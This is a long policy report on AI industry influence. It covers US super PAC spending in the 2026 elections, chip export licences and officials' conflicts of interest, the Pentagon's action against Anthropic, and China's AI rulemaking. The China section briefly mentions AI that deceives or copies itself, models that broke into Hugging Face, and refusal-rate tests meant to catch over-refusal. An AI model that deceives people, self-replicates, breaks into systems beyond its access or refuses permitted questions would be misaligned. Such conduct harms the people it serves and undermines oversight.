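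Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. A majority feared industry would get weak rules or none, while companies using rules to hold back competitors came up in only three interviews. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, although nearly all agreed on preventing harm. This range of goals makes the strict definition hard to apply, because people who disagree about the public interest will also disagree about which policies go against it.

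The counts show what 17 well-placed people were worried about in early 2024, not how often each channel worked. They are also out of date on donations, which came up as important in only four interviews, about 18 months before the first large AI super PAC started.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to "playing victim", and searched 100 news articles for them. Seventy-five were Reuters articles from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The team found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. The most common argument against rules was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles.

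The results depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 forum articles but only two of the 75 from Reuters. Labelling the articles also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately, and their initial choices of mechanisms matched exactly for 21 articles and did not overlap at all for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion.

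Some of the most common mechanisms, such as disregarding existing laws, would not count as capture under the stricter definition, because a company that breaks a privacy law has not changed it. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't measure effects on regulation, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Their evidence shows that the tactics are varied and widely reported, which is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish how much harm the tactics have done.

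As with the EU's Digital Omnibus, a match between what companies asked for and what they got does not prove that lobbying changed the law. A similar case in which nobody lobbied would make a useful comparison. Elections look like an easier test, because American super PACs must report their spending and the results are public.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Since a Supreme Court decision in 2010, companies and rich individuals have funded super PACs, which may not coordinate their spending with candidates. In 2024, the cryptocurrency industry used its main super PAC, Fairshake, to support friends in both parties and attack critics. Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

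AI investors copied the method. They launched the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025, and it had raised $125 million by the end of that year, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that would override state AI laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors. In The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, the group calls the charge that it opposes regulation "flat wrong" and says it wants a transparent national framework.

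Public First began a few months later as a counterweight. It wants stronger safeguards and wants state laws to stay in force until federal rules are strong enough to replace them. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios (2026). Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the non-profit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026.

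Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. According to Anthropic (2026), the non-profit cannot use either donation to influence the election of any candidate. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards.

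The condition on Anthropic's donations may matter less than it appears. Suppose a group has $40 million that it can use freely, and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The group can pay for all its planned education work with the new money and move its own $20 million to elections, which doubles its election budget without breaking the condition. If the group instead spends the donation on additional education work, the condition works as intended.

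Voters cannot easily check which of these happened. Public First Action does not publish a list of its donors, and Anthropic had supplied only $20 million of the $80 million raised by June. Brad Carson, the former congressman who opposes trading state AI laws for a federal one, helps lead the group. He said employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also given money, according to the same article on Lieu's website. If so, some OpenAI employees gave money to oppose a network that OpenAI's president was funding.

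Meta was also funding super PACs to influence AI policy in Texas and California, and Meta and Google were both backing another super PAC, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

### Why the published totals differ

Published figures for the industry's election money range from about $40 million to $250 million, mainly because they count different things. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported in the summer that OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks political money, had counted $43.3 million in AI super PAC spending on congressional races. Sledge (2026) added up what the two main networks spent on primaries alone in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

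Stan takes a total for the whole election cycle from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. According to Citation Needed's *Elections*, the tracker covers federal races and counts super PACs' independent spending for or against candidates, but lists direct donations to candidates separately. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts money given to political groups, whether or not they had spent it. The largest figure, from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), combines the crypto and AI industries.

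| Total | What it counts | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| $43.3 million | AI super PACs' spending on congressional races by the summer | WYSU |
| $50.7 million | The two main networks' spending on primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| Over $180 million | Donations to super PACs and non-profits with industry ties | Campaign Legal Center |
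| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together | White |

White attributes $170 million of the last figure to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI, in line with the tracker. The gap between the $79 million spent and the $180 million donated is larger, but much of it has an ordinary explanation. Anthropic's $40 million could not go to candidates' elections, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. If the $180 million includes both sums, about $40 million remains for state races, general advertising, salaries and other costs.

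The $79 million figure is therefore the best one for judging whether money changed the federal elections. The $180 million figure better measures how much the donors were willing to spend on political influence of every kind.

### The primary in New York's 12th District

More than a quarter of the $79 million went to a single primary. Jerry Nadler was retiring from his safe Democratic seat in Manhattan, so whoever won the party's primary in June 2026 would almost certainly go to Congress. One candidate, Alex Bores, was the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, and he promised to regulate AI at the federal level too.

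Leading the Future made Bores its main target and spent about $8 million against him through one of its super PACs, Think Big. The Public First network spent roughly $13 million to support him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, although Stan puts the figure at $15 million. A super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen also supported Bores. City & State (2026) cites Politico's count of around $18 million in total spending for Bores by these groups.

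Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. With 94% of the ballot scanners reporting, Lasher had 39.04% of the vote and Bores 35.01%, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). Lasher led by 4,284 votes in the election-night count (Saltonstall and Seltz, *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race*, 2026). The super PACs that supported Bores had spent about $500 for each of his 35,822 votes.

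The AI money for Bores came to $18 million, more than double the $8 million from Leading the Future against him. But Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, gave $10 million to a super PAC that backed Lasher, his former aide, as Gothamist reports. That brought the money on the other side to $18 million as well, so the race is not a clear case of money failing.

It is also hard to tell what effect the attacks had. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode AI, argues in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that they backfired. He says Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and the backlash brought him close to winning. But Calvin has an interest in this explanation, and the $18 million of advertising supporting Bores could also have made him popular. Bores might also have closed a four-point gap if nobody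 had attacked him. Lasher was already the favourite, with Nadler's support.

The attacks may have lost Bores the seat, but Leading the Future gained less than his defeat suggests, because the winner, Lasher, was not a vote for the industry either. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told both groups of AI donors that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". He then promised much the same AI policy as Bores, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

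The super PACs may still have influenced politicians elsewhere. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend money partly to send a signal to other politicians. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar law now knows that the industry may spend $8 million to end her career. Rival donors may defend her, as they did Bores, but she cannot count on them to spend as much. If she quietly drops the bill, the industry's influence on her will not show up in any election result.

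Bores told NOTUS that the spending was like a venture capital investment because it could return trillions of dollars. If a friendly federal law were worth $1 trillion to AI investors, spending $100 million would break even if it raised the chance of such a law by a hundredth of a percentage point. Donors could therefore lose nearly every race and still consider the money well spent.

### The general election

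After the primaries, the AI super PACs became more cautious. Less than a week before the November vote, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan.

Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." White puts the AI money for Graham at nearly $4.1 million, while Stan gives $4.8 million. The other sums in the table also come from White. Some of the groups spent their money during the primaries, on candidates who then ran in November.

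| Race | AI money | Result for the spender |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1–4.8 million for Graham | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Won |
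| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts | Won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that promotes AI. All the candidates in the table are Republicans, including Evans, whom Public First opposed.

White found that crypto and AI super PACs spent $74.7 million backing the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races with a known winner. That total reflects crypto spending much more than AI spending, because crypto groups spent over $64 million of it trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, in a race he won. The other eight races account for about $10 million.

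The losses may not show that the AI money was useless, either. Most of the losing candidates the networks backed in November were Republicans, and *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026) describes a very strong election for Democrats, who did more than four points better than public information had suggested. A Republican could have run a better campaign because of the AI money and still lost.

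Previous research also suggests that advertising has little effect in general elections. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. They found more sign of persuasion in primaries, where every candidate has the same party label. But AI groups' spending often failed there too. In the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*).

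### What money can buy in a safe seat

A super PAC can improve its record by supporting candidates who are certain to win, even though its support does not change those results. White reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. The network could then advertise a success rate of about 92%, which may frighten politicians who do not look at the details.

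The money may also earn a politician's gratitude. Someone in a safe seat can stay in Congress for decades and may eventually chair a committee that handles AI bills. A donor who wants a meeting in 2029 might get more from spending $200,000 on this person than $4 million on a close race. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its record is poor evidence that money wins elections. Its spending may still buy influence, despite losses like the one in South Carolina.

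Votes in Congress would be a better test. Researchers could follow the same members over time. If those who received support from AI super PACs became more favourable to overriding state AI laws, and similar members without that support did not, this would be fairly strong evidence that the money had changed their behaviour. Just comparing the two groups' votes would be misleading, because super PACs choose candidates who already agree with them. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, so this evidence doesn't exist yet.

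### Data centres and the limits of money

Voters opposed data centres more than almost anything else the industry wanted. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on the day of the general election. Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped to decide important races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors corporate power, told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much people hated them. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

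This is a counterexample to the idea that a small, rich industry always beats a large public. But data centres are an unusually easy issue for the public to organise around. Families who live near one may share worries about noise, water and electricity bills. They have much more at stake than the citizens who stood to gain $100 each from a safety rule, and they can meet in one town hall.

Few voters follow the rules on frontier models so closely. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, in which AI had risen faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually wins on technical matters that voters ignore, and loses much of its advantage when they pay attention. If he is right, the backlash does far more to stop unwanted data centres than to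 protect a clause on outside audits.

Anger can also produce laws that address the wrong problem. Someone who votes against a data centre because of her electricity bill has not expressed a view on how developers should test models for biological risks. A politician could win her support by blocking the data centre and still let the industry write the safety rules.

### Who is capturing whom?

AI companies and their executives funded both camps, so whichever side won, some winners would have been indebted to part of the industry. White says in the Michigan Public article that the fight mirrors the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic.

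This rivalry gives lawmakers some protection. A member attacked by one camp can hope for help from the other, and each camp has a reason to expose the other's methods. But the protection only covers issues on which the companies disagree. No AI company is likely to pay for candidates who want a heavy tax on AI profits, so a candidate who supports one would have to find donors outside the industry.

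The two camps also accuse each other of wanting captured rules. Metcalf (2025), among others, argues for example that safety regulation entrenches large firms. This is Stigler's argument that established companies welcome rules their competitors cannot afford. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of it on compliance, while a company with $100 million spends 20%. The larger company might support the law even if it did nothing for safety.

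Companies may also ask the government to require what they already do. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large firms might want this so that their competitors bear the same costs. Anthropic published safety frameworks before any law required them, so its support for transparency laws is weak evidence of public spirit. It also supports measures against distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. Such measures would protect Anthropic's products as well as national security. In its July statement, though, Anthropic goes further and asks for independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for governments to block dangerous models, which could cost it a great deal.

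The other accusation, known as reverse regulatory capture, is that companies warn of capture to block rules they dislike. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen described the supporters of AI regulation with the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Yandle's Baptists wanted Sunday bans on alcohol for moral reasons, while the bootleggers wanted them because they could sell illegally when the legal shops were closed. Andreessen presented some AI company leaders as the bootleggers. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of warnings of capture that serve the speaker's own interests, and cite Andreessen's as an example. Andreessen later became one of the largest donors to Leading the Future.

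Motives do not settle either accusation. Evidence about what companies ask for, and what happens after they get it, is more useful.

The entrenchment theory predicts that large developers will privately ask officials for expensive duties that also cover small firms, and will oppose exempting those firms. After the law passes, fewer new developers should appear than in similar places without it. Mistral, a small developer by American standards, lobbied against binding rules in the EU, which fits the theory. But Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. One of their experts also doubted that rules could keep out many competitors when a single training run may cost a billion dollars. California and New York also limit the main duties in their laws to developers with revenue above $500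 million.

That exemption is also a useful test of reverse capture. Someone who sincerely fears for small firms should object less to a law that spares them, and should complain just as loudly when large companies weaken a rule. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against the sponsor of a law with such an exemption, which casts doubt on its sincerity. But the group says it wants national rules instead of a patchwork of state laws, and opposing a leading state legislator is consistent with that.

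A federal bill could test the two explanations if it overrode state laws on frontier models, exempted small developers, and required strict outside audits of large ones. If Leading the Future supported this bill, its complaint about the patchwork of state laws would be much more believable. If it objected to the audits, the patchwork was probably not its main concern. Anthropic would face a similar test if the bill required it to delay a profitable model while a competitor's weaker one stayed on sale.

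## Chip export deals and officials' private interests in the United States

A company needs only an export licence, not a new law, to sell AI chips to China, and a few officials can grant that licence in private. One official's private interests could therefore affect the licensing decision much more than one legislator's could affect a statute.

### How an export licence works

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI models, and it needs the Commerce Department's permission to sell the best of them to China. A company whose chip exceeds the department's published performance thresholds must apply for a licence, naming the buyer and the intended use. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application, and if the departments disagree, the case can go up through several committees to the president. Officials refuse almost every application under a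 "presumption of denial", but judge each sale on its merits under "case-by-case review".

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president decide which goods need a licence, for which countries and on what conditions, as long as he acts for reasons of national security or foreign policy. Congress exempted these decisions from most of the public comment and court review that slow other agencies' rules, and made licence applications confidential.

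There is a good reason to let officials change chip export rules without consulting the public first, because a public draft would give Chinese buyers months to stockpile chips. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence for the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within the earlier thresholds. Public consultation would have delayed this change. But officials can loosen the rules just as quickly, and they did so soon afterwards.

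### The government's share of chip sales

| Date | Decision on sales to China | Government's share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence for the H20 | None |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and its competitor AMD can get licences for the H20 and a similar AMD chip | 15% of revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 | 25% |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department publishes a rule allowing case-by-case review of the H200 | 25%, as an import tariff |

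Trump said openly that he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down to 15%. His press secretary said the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details. Later that August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

Critics argued that the deal violated both the Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act, which prohibits fees for processing a licence application. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported goods because it was based on the value of the cargo, not the services exporters used. A 15% share of revenue is likewise based on the value of sales. The administration could reply that the companies agreed voluntarily, but a company that cannot sell without a licence has little choice.

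The companies were in the best position to sue, but they had good reason not to. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of chips that cost it $5 billion to make, it would pay the government $1.5 billion and keep a profit of $3.5 billion. It might recover the $1.5 billion by suing, but it would risk losing its licences and all the profit on future sales. Critics of the charge would struggle to show the personal injury that federal courts require. An unlawful charge could therefore last for years while both the government and the companies gain from it.

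The January version is easier to defend. The H200s come from Taiwan and must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. Trump's 25% tariff applies when they arrive in the United States, and the Constitution allows tariffs on imports. But opponents could argue that it is really an export tax, because it exempts chips for American data centres.

Administration officials argue that selling older chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and takes business from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Tiahrt (2026) warns in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that new restrictions would harm the American chip industry. Critics reply that Chinese AI companies lack computing power most of all, and that China's armed forces could use it too. People can hold either view without being corrupt. The payments go to the Treasury, not to officials, but they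 give the government a financial reason to approve sales, since every $10 billion of H200s would bring in $2.5 billion.

In April 2025, NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's club. Less than a week later, Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted the chip after all.

### The Emirati chips and World Liberty Financial

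The chip agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is more troubling, because an Emirati investor had paid the president's family.

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family founded with the family of Steve Witkoff, now Trump's special envoy. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Aryam Investment 1, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, agreed to buy 49% of it for $500 million. Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and chairs the Emirati AI company G42. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later and reported that $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family companies.

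In May 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX, an investment fund Tahnoon also chairs, would use its digital dollar for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. The issuer of a digital dollar invests the real dollars that customers pay for it and keeps the interest. At 4% a year, $2 billion would earn $80 million for each year the digital dollars stayed in circulation.

Two weeks after that announcement, Trump visited Abu Dhabi, where the US and UAE governments announced a giant AI data centre campus. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. In November, the Commerce Department approved exports to G42 of the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips.

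Senate Democrats allege that the UAE received a series of favourable decisions after investing heavily in the Trump family's crypto business, according to IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026). In an earlier staff report, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025) accused the family of "corruption of unprecedented scale". They cited a Reuters investigation that put the family's income from crypto sales at more than $800 million in the first half of 2025. Both accusations come from the opposition party.

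Trump said in November 2026 that he knew "nothing" about World Liberty, according to Basis Desk's *Trump Defends World Liberty Financial Stake, Denies Role* (2026). World Liberty has denied that the investment was related to chips. The White House says that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. This differs from a blind trust, in which an independent manager keeps the owner from knowing what it holds.

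The administration also had policy reasons for the chip agreement. The UAE promised to invest heavily in the United States, and it might have turned to Chinese suppliers if refused. The Biden administration had already let Microsoft ship some advanced chips to the UAE under strict conditions, although officials worried about G42's past ties to China.

Trump had a conflict of interest because his family gained from a business partner whose government wanted something from him. The conflict would exist even if he had ignored the money and made the same decision on its merits. Corruption requires more than a conflict of interest, and to prove bribery, prosecutors would have to show that someone agreed to exchange an official act for a payment. The New York Times investigated the chip agreement and the Binance investment in 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in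 return for the other.

On the day it approved the chips for G42, the Commerce Department approved the same number for the Saudi company Humain. This is weak evidence that the UAE could have obtained its chips without the investment, because the Trump family has Saudi business too, including a property developer with a Saudi parent company that pays to use the Trump name. Internal records would be better evidence, especially if they showed whether security officials had objected to the UAE agreement, who overruled any objections, and whether that person knew about the Emirati stake.

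### David Sacks's ethics waivers

Federal law makes it a crime for most executive officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances. The president is exempt and does not have to sell his assets while in office, as Accounting Today's *Trump may net tax windfall in crypto bill divestiture plan* (2026) notes. His advisers are not exempt, but they can get a waiver if their superiors decide that an interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of their work.

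David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and crypto in 2025 and remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. The White House counsel gave him two conflict-of-interest waivers, one for crypto and one for AI. According to the crypto waiver, he and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related assets, including $85 million of his own. The counsel judged that his remaining crypto-related assets were a small part of his wealth.

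That November, the New York Times counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's disclosures, at least 449 of them with ties to AI. The public documents did not show how much the remaining AI investments were worth. In *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, accuses Sacks of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit. Sacks denies having a conflict of interest. His spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money.

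The waivers made it lawful for Sacks to work on AI policy, but they did not remove his financial interest in it. Even a small percentage of a large fortune can be a lot of money, since 1% of $1 billion is $10 million. The lawyer who approved the waivers also worked for the president who wanted Sacks's advice.

Sacks may still believe what he recommends. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he dismisses fears that AI could harm people as "a panic". Someone who thinks AI is safe and promising is more likely to invest in it, so his opinions may have shaped his investments rather than the reverse. The public cannot tell from a waiver which came first, so selling the shares is a better remedy than asking about motives.

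### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

Officials can also use broad discretion to punish a company. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department. The company did not allow the military to use its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts what happened next, based on an appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms. The company refused on 26 February, and five days later Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". On 6 March, his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

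The department wanted to be able to use the models for all lawful purposes. A serious argument for this is that voters can remove a government that misuses weapons but cannot remove a software supplier. A supplier can also alter a model after the armed forces come to depend on it.

Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the department's authority and violated the Constitution, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department could have just ended the contract, but the designation went further and restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work. The entire contract was worth less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at about $14 billion a year, while the designation threatened its business with every firm that works for the Pentagon.

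Hegseth had used two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California found that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products did not pose a meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge found that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on AI.

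On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing national security work. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

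The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. They also show how hard it is to judge officials who may have had both a valid reason and an improper one. In retaliation cases, courts often ask whether the government would have done the same thing if the plaintiff had not spoken out. The equivalent question about the Emirati chips is whether Trump would have approved them if nobody had paid his family. Anthropic could at least ask a judge to decide its question, because it had suffered an obvious injury.

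### Which checks worked?

The courts gave Anthropic an independent but slow hearing. Hegseth acted five days after the company refused his terms, while the appeals court ruled more than six months later, after the department's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed. Courts are much less useful against the chip deals, because both sides were satisfied and outsiders could rarely sue.

The Constitution forbids officials to accept payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. Lawsuits under this clause during Trump's first term ended in 2021 without a Supreme Court ruling on what the clause covers. Basis Desk reports that critics have begun a new legal challenge over World Liberty. They will have to establish that someone other than Congress can sue and that an investment in a family company counts as a payment to the president.

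Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine how officials approved a licence, but no inspector general has authority over the president or White House advisers. Trump also weakened this oversight by firing about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. In September 2025, a judge ruled that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.

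Disclosure law revealed more about Sacks's interests than about Trump's. Journalists could count Sacks's investments because he had to list them. Trump also files a yearly report, but the public learned from a newspaper who had bought the 49% stake, months after the government had approved chips for the buyer's AI company. The press probably did the most to reveal these conflicts, although reporters cannot demand documents or reverse a decision.

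Congress had little effect on chip export policy in 2025. The Senate passed the Gain AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got the measure removed from the annual defence bill. The act's sponsor, Republican senator Jim Banks, says the administration put its core principles into the January 2026 rule on the H200, according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026).

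The companies did less well in 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the next defence bill, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports. Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften them, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. But on 8 December, a senior House Republican released a final text that still contained all three:

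- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.
- **The Chip Security Act** would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling.
- **The MATCH Act** would press American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) credits fresh criticism of Huang with pushing lawmakers to back the export-control package. Huang had admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer that prosecutors are investigating over chip smuggling. American officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang denies sharing sensitive information, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and China rejects the spying allegation. The lawmakers' response fits Culpepper's theory that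 business loses much of its advantage when the public pays attention. But the bills were already months old, so the scandal was not the only cause.

*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote on the bill as early as that week. The bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. The article quotes a former Biden official who considers the MATCH Act weaker than its original version.

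If the bill passes, officials will have less freedom to permit sales of the best chips, but they could still license the H200. The Commerce Department would first have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, break existing controls or give unauthorised users remote access to the chips, and it could no longer give blanket approval. Members of Congress would have a written justification to check, which they did not have in August 2025.

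Lawmakers have discussed using a separate cryptocurrency bill to limit the president's own investments. In September, Republicans said Trump had agreed to sell any "significant" interest in a company that issues cryptocurrencies or place it in a blind trust, according to PBS News' *Republicans say Trump agreed to new ethics rules to get crypto bill* (2026). Such a rule could cover World Liberty, but it would not cover shares in AI companies.

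## China: fast rules without independent checks

American officials could loosen the chip rules within months because Congress did not have to vote. Chinese ministries make most of the country's AI law in a similar way, by issuing binding "measures" on their own authority. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, votes only on laws of a higher rank. China can therefore make AI rules quickly, but its example suggests that slowness is not the main obstacle to making good ones.

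### How a ministry makes an AI rule

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has led most of this work. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang (2024) explains that the CAC is both a government agency and an organ of the Chinese Communist Party. The CAC takes its authority from a party commission chaired by President Xi Jinping, and it originally handled cybersecurity and controlled online information.

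*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes how China makes an AI rule. A new technology or a scandal creates a problem, and the party's priorities determine how officials see it. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies then debate solutions, within limits on what they may say. Finally, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes a draft and brings in other ministries to sign the finished rule, which gives them a reason to help enforce it. Xi has dictated the details on some other subjects, but Sheehan found no sign that he had done so for the AI rules.

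Each of China's AI rules covers one group of uses. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and chatbots in 2023. When officials find a gap, they write another rule. They finished the deepfake rule five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That rule technically covered AI-generated text, but it relied on labels, which suit a fake video better than a chatbot's answers, so the CAC published a draft chatbot rule less than five months later.

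The narrow rules share a national registry. Since 2022, companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file details of them there, including the training data and a security self-assessment. The CAC publishes a shortened version of each filing. It added deepfake tools and chatbots to the same registry, and some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app. In early meetings about these filings, CAC officials reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and company staff resorted to metaphors. Officials learn about the technology from such meetings, but companies decide how to explain it.

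A chatbot that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment before launch. Zhang describes this as a licensing requirement. Regulators approved the first group of chatbots in August 2023. The founder of the technology company Baidu said in January 2024 that China had 238 large language models, but only about 40 had approval. The others were not necessarily illegal, since a model that a company uses internally or sells only to other businesses needs no approval.

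### Testing a chatbot with a question bank

A 2024 technical standard, which became a national standard in 2025, sets out how to test a chatbot. The developer compiles at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, including subversion, discrimination and leaks of trade secrets. Human testers try at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

Two smaller question banks test when the chatbot refuses to answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions the developer has marked as forbidden, and no more than 5% of a permitted set that includes questions about Chinese politics and history. The second requirement stops a developer from passing by making the chatbot refuse everything.

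This is a much clearer target than the "appropriate" accuracy that the EU's AI Act requires, and an official can check the result by repeating part of the test. But a percentage suits failures that are common and minor. A chatbot that answers 15 out of 300 forbidden questions still passes, which may be tolerable if the answers are insults but not if they are instructions for making a biological weapon.

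Zhang found that a draft of the standard dealt mainly with content and neglected other kinds of safety. The 2024 version warns developers about AI that can deceive people or copy itself, but sets no test for either. The models that broke into Hugging Face might have passed the standard's tests, because its test questions cover what a model writes, not what it does with access to a computer.

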